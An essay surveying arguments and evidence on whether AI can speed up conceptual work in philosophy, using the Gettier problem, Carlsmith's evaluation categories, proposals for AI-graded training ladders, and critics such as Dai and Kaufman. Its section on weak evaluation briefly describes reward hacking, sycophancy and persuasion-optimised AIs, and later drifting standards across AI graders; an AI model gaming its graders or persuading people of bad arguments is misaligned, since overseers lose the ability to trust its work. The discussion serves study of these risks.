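# Can AI speed up conceptual work in philosophy and science? The arguments and the evidence

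## What conceptual work is and why it is hard to check

Conceptual work means clarifying, revising or inventing concepts, and assessing arguments about questions that have no available answers to check against and no agreed method. Philosophers do it when they ask what knowledge is or whether people have free will. Scientists and engineers also do it when they ask what would make a lending decision fair, or a machine transparent to the people who rely on it. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can produce and assess it, now write fluent arguments on all of these questions, but researchers disagree about how much conceptual work they can do.

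A single question can show what the work consists of: does a justified true belief always count as knowledge?

### From definition to counterexample to repair

The question concerns knowledge that something is the case, such as knowing that a shop is open. A definition of it should list conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in its revision of January 2026, gives the traditional list. A person S knows that P if and only if

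1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Each condition rules out cases that are not knowledge. Nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. On the usual view, people also can't know something they don't believe. The third condition rules out lucky guesses. If William feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, he doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

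In conceptual analysis, philosophers propose a definition and test it against cases. The definition has to hold in every possible case, so an imagined case can refute it just as a real one can.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, a three-page paper by Edmund Gettier (1963), gives two such cases. Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. In one case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because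 he based it on a count of Jones's coins and the false belief that Jones would get the job.

Cases like this are much older than Gettier. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who sees a mirage, walks to the spot and happens to find water there under a rock. *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025) traces the search for a definition of knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. But it was Gettier's 1963 paper that set off decades of attempts to repair the definition.

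An obvious repair adds a fourth condition, that S does not infer P from anything false. Smith inferred his belief from the falsehood that Jones would get the job, so he correctly fails to count as knowing under the new definition. But the definition fails in other cases. Suppose James, on a park bench, sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is actually looking at a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog sits a few feet away, hidden from him. James's belief is true and justified, and he arguably didn't infer it from anything, because he formed it just by looking. He still seems to have been lucky in a way that rules out knowledge.

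After three decades of such exchanges, Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that repairs of this type were bound to fail. If an extra condition is independent of truth, belief and justification, some justified belief will meet it and still be false. The case can then be changed so that the belief is true by luck. She applied this method to Alvin Plantinga's proposal that the believer's faculties must be working properly in a suitable environment. Mary sees her husband's brother in the living room and mistakes him for her husband, whom he closely resembles. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is false, though nothing is wrong with her eyes or the light. If her husband happens to be in the room as well, her belief is true, but only by luck, so she still doesn't know that he is there.

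Zagzebski's argument rules out a whole family of definitions at once but does not supply one that works. Some philosophers have since added a condition that excludes luck, but they then have to say which kind of luck they mean, since a person who wins an encyclopedia in a raffle can still learn things from it. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as too basic to define in terms of anything else. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll by an online index of philosophical writing, show that philosophers are far from agreement. Of about a thousand who answered the question, 24% accepted or leaned towards justified true belief, 32% towards some other analysis and 31% towards no analysis.

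That first figure is surprising because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists (specialists in the theory of knowledge) almost universally accept that the definition has counterexamples. But not everyone in the poll was an epistemologist, and a few philosophers keep the definition by demanding a justification so strong that no false belief could have it.

Philosophers can also keep a definition and reject the usual verdict on a case that conflicts with it. In one case, Henry drives through a county full of barn facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and happens to be looking at the one real barn when he thinks "there is a barn". Philosophers use the story to draw out the verdict that he doesn't know this, since he was only lucky to be looking at that barn. Ernest Sosa defines knowledge as belief that is true because of the believer's skill, just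 as a good archer's shot hits the target because of the archer's skill. Henry's eyesight worked properly, so on one natural reading the definition implies that he does know. Sosa keeps the definition, accepts that Henry knows, and tries to explain why that sounds odd.

People sometimes revise the principle and sometimes the judgement about a case, until the two fit together. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, a term from John Rawls, who used it for ethics. Careful people do conceptual work in roughly this way, which shows why the results are so hard to check. A physicist who distrusts a reading can repeat the measurement, but nobody can measure whether Henry knows, and two people who adjust with equal care may reach different conclusions. Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, notes that philosophers have begun to question even the standard verdicts on Gettier's cases.

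### Questions without an answer key

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that covers the knowledge question and many others. A question is conceptual if nobody can realistically get at a ground truth (an independently known right answer) and there is no widely accepted method for resolving it. People can still make progress on such questions by considering and debating arguments.

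The clause about method excludes mathematics. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true, but mathematicians agree that a proof or a disproof would settle it, so it is not a conceptual question. Whether some chemical causes cancer is not one either, since toxicologists know what evidence to collect.

Many real problems are only partly conceptual. Cooper and colleagues give the example of combining many people's preferences into one decision, as a voting rule does. What properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual question, and so is whether a particular formula captures what people mean by a fair outcome. But once someone has written the desired properties down as axioms, whether any rule can satisfy them all is a mathematical question. A proof that none can would settle that question, but people would still have to decide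 which axiom to give up. Anyone who reports that a computer has "solved" such a problem therefore needs to say which part it solved.

Cooper and colleagues argue that even when nobody knows the answer, arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, especially when one can see what the other side has already said. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Bob could object that our moral reactions seem to depend on more than consequences, as in the thought experiments about diverting a runaway trolley, or that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A reader with no opinion on utilitarianism can still see that the trolley objection challenges a more central part of the view but relies on intuition, and that the infinity objection is harder to dispute but matters less, especially if Alice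 has already restricted her theory to finite cases.

Cooper and colleagues admit that they can give little theoretical justification for this. Their evidence is that opponents in philosophical debates often agree on which arguments are important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This evidence is suggestive, but people can agree that an argument is important without agreeing that it is sound. Cooper and colleagues built their collection to test how well people and language models agree when they rate arguments one by one.

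### Three ways of judging research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar boundary for a practical reason in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, or in line with human values. To work out which parts of that research AI could take on, Carlsmith sorts research fields by how people evaluate work in them.

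In some fields, people can measure progress with a number. For example, developers training a language model to predict text can compute its prediction error, change something, and compute the error again. Carlsmith calls these fields "number go up" domains.

In normal science the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was good, whether the hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is correct. People have still judged such work rather well, which Carlsmith credits to empirical feedback (correcting ideas by experiment and observation) and formal checks (verifying work by the rules of mathematics or logic). He thinks judgement gets worse where these are scarce. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments, which makes it harder for both to settle disputes.

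Conceptual research, Carlsmith's remaining category, has neither to rely on. People think about the work, argue about it and come to a view, but they don't later get an answer to check that view against. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. A forecast does eventually prove true or false, but that doesn't help someone who must judge it today.

Carlsmith classifies work by how it is evaluated, not by how much talent it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could check it by calculation and observation. If an AI system invented a good new concept in physics, physicists might confirm it quickly, whereas an equally good concept in ethics might be argued over for a long time, making it harder to show what the system had achieved.

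Weak evaluation is an obstacle to automation because developers rely on evaluation to improve a system. They can train it directly on an evaluation signal, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, or they can keep adjusting it until they see the output improve. Both methods fail when the signal is poor. The evaluator may not know how to judge the output. The system may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, or learn to flatter the evaluator's biases, which they call sycophancy. For example, if a developer trains a model to write counterexamples to definitions of knowledge and the raters favor vivid stories, the model will learn to write more vivid stories, whether or not they are better counterexamples.

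The same difficulty arises with human authors, but it is milder. Readers usually have some evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, and they rely on it when they cannot check every step. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system.

He does not conclude that AI will learn conceptual research last. Feedback on an argument doesn't have to wait for lab results, and he already found the models of 2025 decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. He also thinks analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on what counts as good work, even when they disagree about the answers. He worries about whether people could tell good work from bad reliably enough to trust large amounts of it.

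### What could count as progress

Whether AI speeds up conceptual work depends on what counts as progress. The strictest standard counts only settled answers. David Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, thinks that philosophy obviously makes progress and that the interesting question is why it doesn't make more. His central claim, quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *david chalmers argument junkie*, is that philosophers have not converged in large numbers on the truth about the big questions. Part of his explanation is that argument lacks experiment's "power to compel agreement", as the blog Leiter Reports (2017) quotes him. By this standard, sixty years of work on Gettier's problem look like a failure.

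A more generous standard is understanding, which means grasping why something holds well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. *What is philosophical progress?* argues that philosophy progresses when it puts people in a position to understand more, by giving them a better picture of how phenomena depend on one another. Distinctions and counterexamples can then count as progress in their own right. Those in the literature on knowledge let a reader separate the luck of finding good evidence, as with the raffle and the encyclopedia, from the luck of being right in spite of the evidence, as with the mirage. The philosopher Keren adds that if understanding is philosophy's main goal, widespread disagreement does not show that philosophers are making little progress. Many of his colleagues would accept the premise. When PhilPapers asked for the most important aim of philosophy and allowed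 several answers, 56% chose understanding and 42% truth or knowledge.

People can also learn which arguments fail. Zagzebski's recipe, for example, shows that adding one more independent condition won't work. Even philosophers who agree on nothing else can use results like hers, provided that they can rely on one another's findings. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) points out that the profession behaves oddly here. Philosophers break the big questions into ever smaller ones and publish thousands of papers on them, as though everyone were building on everyone else's results, while many of them worry that there is no progress at all.

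Shan argues in *Philosophy doesn't need a concept of progress* that we can drop the concept because we can understand the history of philosophy without it. That may be right for historians, but comparing what people and machines contribute requires some measure of progress. Settled answers would be a poor measure, since people so rarely produce them. It is more reasonable to count as conceptual progress any lasting gain in concepts, distinctions or knowledge of the strengths and weaknesses of arguments, whether or not it settles the question.

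### Three claims about AI, and two positions

People who say that AI can do conceptual work may mean any of three things.

- **AI can assist people.** A philosopher asks a model for cases that might break a definition, gets twenty, throws away eighteen and thinks hard about the other two.
- **AI can produce good conceptual work alone.** A model comes up with something like Zagzebski's recipe, and states and defends it well enough to satisfy experts, without a person steering it along the way.
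- **AI can take over the work without loss.** People could stop doing it themselves and nothing worth having would disappear.

People often offer evidence for one of these as evidence for another. A model that suggests useful cases may be unable to tell which of its suggestions are useful, in which case it can assist but not work alone. The step from working alone to taking over is larger still. Carlsmith distinguishes AI that does research as well as the best human experts from what he calls "hand-off", where people no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. A model could reach expert level and still need human supervision. Even if supervision became unnecessary, part of the point of asking what knowledge is may be for someone to understand it, and a correct answer that nobody had worked through might not achieve that.

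Some researchers hold that AI can do much of this work quickly and well. They think it can assist people, and they expect it to produce good work alone, if it does not already. In their view, a machine can learn to produce cases, draw distinctions and find the gap in an argument, just as it can learn other skills, and the difficulty of checking the results is a practical problem on which people and machines can make progress. Only some of them say that people could leave the work to AI altogether.

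Others hold that conceptual work depends on human judgement, so AI cannot do it well unless people decide which cases matter and which verdicts to keep. A different objection is that the point of the work is human understanding, so people would lose something by handing it over even if AI did it superbly. People who hold either view can welcome AI as an assistant.

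## The case for AI that does philosophy

One optimistic case considers AI only as an assistant. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* (2023), Clay and Ontiveros compare AI with writing. If every book, article and notebook vanished overnight, philosophers would lose much of what they know of one another's work, and their successors would have to rely on memory and talk. Clay and Ontiveros thought that AI could matter as much to philosophy as writing does.

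Clay and Ontiveros discuss AI tools for philosophers and set aside artificial philosophers. The simplest tools would find relevant papers or summarise a debate. A more ambitious one would record which positions support or undermine which others, so that a philosopher of language could learn that her theory commits her to a view about ethics. They argue that such tools would make philosophers better at finding errors, objections and alternatives, and so more likely to hold true views or at least get closer to the truth. They count either as progress. But they think people would have to check whether one claim really supports another, so the pace of progress would still depend partly on people.

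A year later, Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on automating the thinking itself. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, he defined philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking, "without the ability to observe answers". Entrants could write about what sorts of philosophy language models do well, or whether the problem would solve itself as AI improved.

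AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists 14 prizewinners out of 90 entries. One winner, Jimmy Alfonso Licon, argued that philosophers who care about discovering deep truths have a reason to help build artificial philosophers, since people have always handed tasks to whoever does them better. His argument applies only to philosophers who want the truths discovered and don't much mind who understands them.

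### Three premises and a 60% chance

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives a fuller argument. The author is a philosophy blogger who uses that pen name, and wrote the piece in July 2026 as a guest post for Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI. The argument has three premises:

1. Philosophy needs little contact with the physical world, so AI could make progress in it quickly.
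2. Humans know many things that they cannot verify, although evolution did not select them for philosophical knowledge. Machines may be able to acquire such knowledge too.
3. Advanced AI would supply a vast amount of intellectual labour, and some of it could go into better methods for getting AI to do philosophy.

Bentham's Bulldog draws two conclusions from these. The first is that it is possible in principle to create AIs that find the correct answers to major moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds of this at "maybe 60%", which is a personal judgement and not a calculation, and gives no date. The second is that even if AIs never find those answers, they will probably get closer to them than humans do.

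Newcomb's problem illustrates the first premise. An open box contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. No experiment would help you decide whether to take one box or both, because you already have all the facts you need. Philosophers likewise spent the thirty-one years between Gettier's paper and Zagzebski's general argument thinking, writing and reading, all of which an AI could do faster. But the premise concerns speed and not quality, as Bentham's Bulldog grants, so an AI that reasons badly would produce bad arguments faster.

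The second premise has to show that AI would do philosophy well. People know some things that observation can't settle, such as that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false traces of a past. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that philosophers have knowledge of this kind too, for example that logical positivism is false. Positivists, some of them serious thinkers, held that a statement has meaning only if experience could verify it or it is true by definition. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and the ability to recognize that positivism is false came as a by-product. Developers who want AIs that think clearly will aim at philosophical skill more directly than evolution did, so they should get more of it.

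But people may be good at some of these questions only because the answers depend on people. If moral facts are facts about what humans would value after ideal reflection, humans would naturally have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the existence of God and the nature of time don't depend on anyone's attitudes. And if morality does, an AI should find moral questions easier, because it could study those attitudes.

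A related worry is that some insights require consciousness. A system that has never felt pain might not see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs learn human intuitions from human text, and that people could build conscious AIs if the work required them. The first answer explains how an AI could judge familiar cases correctly, but it is less reassuring about new cases, for which the text contains no verdict.

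The comparison with evolution has a bigger weakness. Aiming directly at philosophical skill is an advantage only if developers can tell when they have succeeded. They have to rely on graders' approval, and eloquence sways graders. Evolution selected human reasoning partly for how well it dealt with the physical world, where eloquence makes no difference.

The third premise faces the same difficulty. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that designing a method for answering unverifiable questions might require already being able to answer them. A million AI researchers need some way to tell better ethical reasoning from worse before they can improve a method for training it.

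Bentham's Bulldog judges current models' answers to be worse than those of PhD students and professional philosophers but better than those of most undergraduates. Carlsmith judged the models of 2025 similarly. Both judgments are impressions, and tests in which people and models rate the same arguments are better evidence.

Bentham's Bulldog expects, at a minimum, sharper versions of today's models. These would state claims more precisely and find better objections than the best human philosophers, but they would probably still disagree about the big questions, as philosophers do. AIs might become better philosophers than this by default, if whatever makes a system generally intelligent also makes it good at philosophy. But reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, in which case an AI that started from false assumptions could end up with beliefs that are consistent but false.

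### Training without a known method

The writer Michael Dickens doubts that developers know how to make AI good at philosophy. He defines philosophy roughly as the problems left over after people have moved the ones they know how to study into separate fields, such as logic and physics. If nobody has a method for the remaining problems, nobody knows how to train an AI to solve them or how to judge whether the training worked. He therefore expects powerful AI to be worse at philosophy than at skills that are easier to measure.

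Bentham's Bulldog compares AIs with people, while Dickens compares an AI's philosophy with its other abilities. Both could be right, because an AI might be better at philosophy than any human and still be far better at engineering than at philosophy. New technology would then raise hard questions faster than humans or AIs could think them through.

Dickens makes an exception for proofs, which others can check. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, for example, proved that any theory of population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people, must accept at least one counterintuitive conclusion. Dickens asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for three new impossibility proofs. They passed a quick check, but he found only the first somewhat interesting, and its result seemed obvious to him. Another was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen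 published in 1970. The trial was small and informal, but the results fit his argument. Claude could write something that looked like a valid proof, but it was poor at choosing something worth proving, which can't be checked formally.

Wei Dai, who describes himself as self-taught in AI and philosophy, reaches a similar view in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) by comparing philosophy with image generation. Dai had noticed that image generators drew convincing landscapes but gave people hands with four or six fingers. Developers could expect to fix this because anyone can spot a bad hand, and someone can take more photographs if the training data contains too few good ones. Image generators did later get much better at hands. Good philosophical text is also scarce, but nobody can quickly produce more of it, and it's hard to tell whether a model has become better at philosophy.

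Dai has a deeper worry about depending on AI to do philosophy when nobody understands what philosophical progress consists of. AI might not become good enough in time, or it might change the course of philosophy by leading people to accept conclusions that are plainly wrong or that they would never have reached on their own. He thinks people fall for bad philosophical ideas very easily, yet collectively make progress over the long run in some way that remains mysterious. AI could make people more likely to accept bad ideas and could disrupt that long-run progress, and nobody would know what to protect because nobody knows how the progress happens.

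The essay competition partly supports him. Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for an essay that defined philosophy as deriving new ontologies, meaning ways of dividing reality into domains that people can study separately. Two of the judges, the philosophers David Manley and Bradford Saad, liked the ambition but thought the definition covered only part of what philosophers do. A runner-up essay singled out a certain kind of deduction as the skill language models need for philosophy, but Manley saw no convincing case that philosophical reasoning is especially deductive. If people who have thought hard about the skill can't agree on what it is, a developer can hardly train a model to have it.

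Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as a science whose methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. He thinks it advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, argues that if he is right, an AI system that can carry out the methods of science should also be able to carry out those of philosophy, and many copies could work on small parts of a problem at once.

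The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A commenter argues that the reply is hard to accept. If philosophy is just another science, it's odd that people understand how it works so much less well than they understand mathematics or learning from evidence. Logic and set theory give mathematicians a formal account of what they do, and Solomonoff induction is an idealised mathematical model of learning from evidence. These accounts are imperfect, but philosophers have nothing remotely like them for philosophy.

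In another reply, a commenter on Dai's post asked why ordinary training wouldn't be enough, since models can learn from the existing philosophical literature and people can rate their answers. If the results were poor, the commenter argued, people would notice and wouldn't trust the AI with philosophy, just as they wouldn't employ an AI as a mathematician if they thought it was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that developers may end up with AIs optimised for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments.

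### Letting each generation grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog has a proposal, the "escalating ladder", that would make the most of whatever ability people have to recognise good philosophy. It resembles scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI helps people evaluate work that they could not evaluate alone. It goes as follows:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AIs on them. They look at how well an AI reasons, and try to ignore whether they agree with its conclusions.
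2. Developers modify the AIs to score higher, until some of them are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
3. Those AIs grade the next generation in the same way, and developers train the new AIs on the grades.
4. The new AIs grade the generation after them, and so on.

The plan assumes that at every step, a grader can recognise philosophy better than its own, as people often can. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, did very good philosophy than to do it at his level. Gettier's paper is an even clearer example. Hardly anyone would have thought of Smith and the ten coins, but most readers can see within a few minutes that the case counts against the definition.

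Suppose the first people to grade AI philosophy had been positivists, who held that most of metaphysics, the study of what fundamentally exists, was meaningless. A positivist would have seen a brilliant argument about the nature of time as a confused answer to a meaningless question. He could have honestly given it a low grade while judging only its competence, and the next generation of AIs would have learned to avoid such arguments. Graders recognise excellent work more easily when it meets standards they already have, but some of the best philosophy changes those standards.

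Grading for competence rather than agreement is hard even without such a gulf. In the comments on the Williamson post, one person gave Newcomb's problem as an example of how people get stuck in wrong answers. He was amazed that someone could admit that people who take only the closed box leave richer on average, and still argue for taking both. Another commenter replied that this difference in winnings is practically part of the problem, so anyone surprised that people accept it and still take both boxes has probably misunderstood their view. The first commenter accepted this, along with the point that some people who take both boxes set aside the possibility of a perfect predictor because they think it would leave them no free choice to make. A grader who held his original view would have mistaken disagreement for a lack of skill, though the exchange also suggests that graders can correct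 one another by arguing.

Errors of this sort could build up. If, for illustration, each generation of AIs had a 90% chance of passing on sound standards, and one failure spoiled everything after it, the chance of getting through ten generations would be about 35% (0.9^10). People could lower the risk by checking along the way. But after the first few generations the AIs would be writing philosophy that people find hard to follow, so the checks would get weaker as the standards moved further from their origin.

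Skill in philosophy also might not lead to any one answer. Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal utilitarian might be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal Kantian, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Bentham's Bulldog replies with an analogy to biology, where a certain level of competence lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists also had fossils and living species to study, so the analogy would be stronger if it came from a field where competence alone had led people to agree.

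Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, suspects that parts of philosophy, especially ethics, may have no objectively correct method. When people consider whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, for example, several ways of extending their existing moral ideas might be equally reasonable. People might still care that an AI extends those ideas in the way they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to become capable of this kind of philosophy eventually. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it, since an AI can know how people would reason and still reason differently. A small preference for some other style of reasoning could grow from one generation of AI graders to the next, with every generation rating it highly.

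### Choosing a way of reasoning by its results

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan may be one from Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term consequences of AI. It relies much less on philosophical graders. Developers would first train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or basic rules for forming beliefs. One AI might trust intuitions more than another, or prefer a simple theory to one that fits the data slightly better. The AIs would then compete on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would ask the winners the uncheckable questions and trust their answers.

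The plan assumes that a good method in one domain is good in the other. Some support for this comes from Carlsmith's suggestion that philosophers may already borrow some of their habits, such as a preference for simple theories, from fields where those habits have led to correct answers.

But suppose one AI strongly prefers simple theories, while another gives more weight to verdicts on particular cases. The first makes better forecasts and finds better physical laws, so it wins. People then ask it whether justified true belief is knowledge. It keeps the simple definition and dismisses the verdict on Smith as a stray intuition, whereas the losing AI would have dropped the definition. Does the winner's record in physics show that it is right about Smith?

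In physics, an odd reading may come from a faulty instrument, and a simple law that doesn't fit it can still predict thousands of later readings. No later observation will show whether Smith's belief was knowledge. People also developed the concept of knowledge for everyday purposes, so it may be complicated. Dai had a similar doubt in 2023. The methods people use in science and philosophy don't look much alike, so he was suspicious of the idea that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for both.

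Some of the rules might also never affect the results of the competition. For example, an AI's forecast of next year's inflation doesn't depend on how much weight it gives to the intuition that it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley. Two AIs could tie on every checkable question and still disagree about the trolley, and the competition would give no reason to believe one over the other.

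Bentham's Bulldog accepts that correct moral views may depend on the right starting intuitions, and offers two replies. The first is that training a superintelligence might improve its intuitions in general. For instance, people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and an AI need not make that mistake. This reply may well hold for known biases. The second is that if even this plan can't produce AIs that are good at philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure anyone that an AI had the right answers. That shows at most that the plan is the best available, and it could still be unreliable.

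A useful intermediate test would be the "science of philosophy" on Cotton-Barratt's list of questions for the 2024 competition. Researchers would test how well models think through new questions while withholding the true answers. For example, they could train an AI only on texts from before 1800 and ask it whether matter consists of atoms, which philosophers had debated since antiquity without being able to observe the answer. Repeating this with other old puzzles could show which rules of reasoning work well on questions that looked philosophical at the time. The sample would be skewed, because it could include only questions that science later settled. In ethics, as Carlsmith points out, researchers can find out what people came to agree on, but not whether they were right to agree.

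### When separate AIs agree

Bentham's Bulldog would combine several methods, compare AIs from different training runs and trust the answers they converge on. Clay and Ontiveros also take convergence as evidence of truth, provided the thinkers are of roughly equal ability, free of serious biases and able to talk to one another, so that they converge for the right reasons. AIs trained on much the same text may well share biases.

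How strongly agreement among AIs supports an answer depends partly on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three AIs each get a certain kind of yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and neither answer is more likely beforehand. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer has about a 93% chance of being right (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)). If they learned exactly the same mistakes from the same text, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time. Agreement can even count against an answer. If the text is misleading enough that each AI is right only 40% of the time, and their mistakes are otherwise independent, a unanimous answer has about a 23% chance of being right.

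Agreement between AIs trained on similar text would show that an answer isn't a fluke of a single training run, and that this body of text, with current training methods, tends to produce it. The reason might be that the arguments are good, or that most of the writers shared an assumption. With a physical question, people can find out which by checking some of the answers, but they can't do this with a philosophical one. Human philosophers have the same problem to a lesser degree, since they read one another's books.

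Current models agree that pointless, intense pain is bad, but their agreement adds almost no evidence, because the people who wrote their training text thought so too. Agreement would be stronger evidence if an AI trained to reason as a Kantian and another trained to reason as a utilitarian both gave up the same principle, for a reason that hardly appears in their training text. People could then examine the reason themselves, and if it was a good one, the number of AIs that accepted it would matter much less.

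## The case that conceptual work needs human understanding

Some philosophers think AI can't do good work on many concepts because it lacks the experience those concepts depend on. Others would object even to an AI whose answers were always right, because a person who simply accepted them would not be doing everything that philosophy, or morality, requires. Another worry is that the right answer to some questions is just the one people would accept after careful thought, so an AI could reason very well in its own way and still get it wrong.

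### Concepts that depend on feeling

In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, published on the blog Leiter Reports in August 2026, the philosopher Daniel Kaufman attacked colleagues who had taken up language models in their research. He wrote that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all presuppose human feelings and perceptions, and he regards a language model as statistical software that has neither. He asked how it could help a philosopher understand things that it "cannot feel, see, hear, or care about".

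His argument seems to go like this:

1. Only someone with the relevant feelings or perceptions can fully grasp concepts such as beauty, obligation or pain.
2. Language models have no feelings or perceptions.
3. So language models can't fully grasp these concepts.
4. So they can't do good philosophical work on them, or help anyone else do it.

The last step of this argument is weak. Behaviourists held that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, such as wincing and crying out. Hilary Putnam replied by imagining "super-spartans", who feel pain as much as anyone but have trained themselves to show no sign of it. A system that had only read about pain could have suggested this case, since people have written a great deal about hiding pain. A reader who has been in pain could then see from their own experience that the case counts against the behaviourists. So even if language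 models don't grasp what pain is, they could still help someone who does.

The argument is stronger against an AI that works alone, because then nobody who has felt pain is there to reject the bad cases. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, questions the kind of answer that Bentham's Bulldog gave, that models learn human intuitions from human text. Even if Claude can model moral judgement in what it writes, it may not have exercised judgement before writing it. The article borrows this distinction from Aristotle, who observed that people can produce something grammatical by chance or under someone else's guidance, without having the skill.

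A good counterexample is good however its author came up with it, just as a sentence that someone gets right by luck is still grammatical. Aristotle's distinction between getting something right by luck and getting it right through knowledge matters more when the case is new, since a model that has learned only what people say about pain might misjudge a creature unlike any they have described. The fact that models are software doesn't settle whether they make such mistakes, but researchers can partly test for them by comparing models' verdicts on unfamiliar cases with people's.

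Bentham's Bulldog's other answer was to build conscious AIs. Bentham's Bulldog adds that even philosophers who think consciousness depends on what a thing is made of usually allow that the right kind of digital mind could have it. But developers would need some way to tell whether they had succeeded. A mathematician who works in AI, commenting on Kaufman's post, pointed out that developers currently train models to say they aren't conscious, and could easily build one that insisted it was conscious. A model's answer would therefore be very weak evidence of whether it was conscious.

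Even if Kaufman's argument succeeds, it applies to only part of philosophy. Another commenter said Kaufman's description didn't fit formal philosophy, because logic and parts of metaphysics are about proving things. Zagzebski also didn't obviously need to have felt anything in particular to write her recipe for breaking definitions of knowledge. So Kaufman has, at most, an argument that AI can't produce good work alone on concepts tied to feeling, and that people therefore couldn't hand that work over to it.

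### Who the understanding is for

Spiegel (2026) asks two separate questions in his title, *Can we automate philosophy through AI? And should we want to?* The second would remain even if an AI could do all of this work well.

Kaufman thinks that enthusiasts for AI misunderstand what philosophy is for. As he describes them, they want to accumulate important truths, and they ask whether anyone would care how researchers had found a cure for cancer, so long as it worked. He replies that philosophy will never accumulate truths in this way. Philosophers have disagreed for millennia about free will, the basis of morality and much else, and theories that someone has "soundly refuted" keep returning. He thinks philosophy is much more like literature, because philosophers express their own history, outlook and voice in their work as well as saying something about its subject. He also sees philosophy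 as a Socratic conversation, and he is dismayed that philosophers with two dozen colleagues down the corridor prefer to sit alone with a chatbot.

The historical part of this is open to doubt. In the comments, the philosopher David Wallace called it a selection effect. Whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer were once philosophical questions. People made enormous progress on them, and the questions moved into sciences of their own. If settled questions tend to leave philosophy, the ones that remain will always look impossible to settle. Wallace added that people have also permanently rejected some moral claims, such as the claim that slavery is acceptable. Kaufman replied only to the moral example. He wouldn't credit philosophers with that change, and he warned that such a consensus can reverse.

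Another commenter told Kaufman that even if philosophers never settle the big questions, they might discover smaller truths, such as that one view has an unexpected consequence or that two others are incompatible. If there are no such truths, the commenter argued, it's hard to see why anyone should do philosophy, except perhaps as a good game like chess. But if there are, the commenter asked, why couldn't AI help find them? A.B. Jimenez-Cordero made a similar point about "results", meaning knowledge of which objections damage which theories. Much of the work of finding results consists of trying one objection or variant of a theory after another, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this.

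Kaufman later said he had never denied that philosophy makes progress, only that it makes the kind many philosophers imagine. But a philosopher named Mitchell-Yellin had already given a better answer to the dilemma in the same thread. Even if philosophy aims at important truths, it doesn't follow that philosophers should hand the work to language models. They may gain something by grasping a truth through their own effort, alone or with others, and this may be worth more than the time they would save. This argument requires only that some of the value of the work lies in the understanding people gain by doing it, and that they wouldn't gain as much from a finished answer. It can hold even if philosophy is unlike literature and its questions can be settled.

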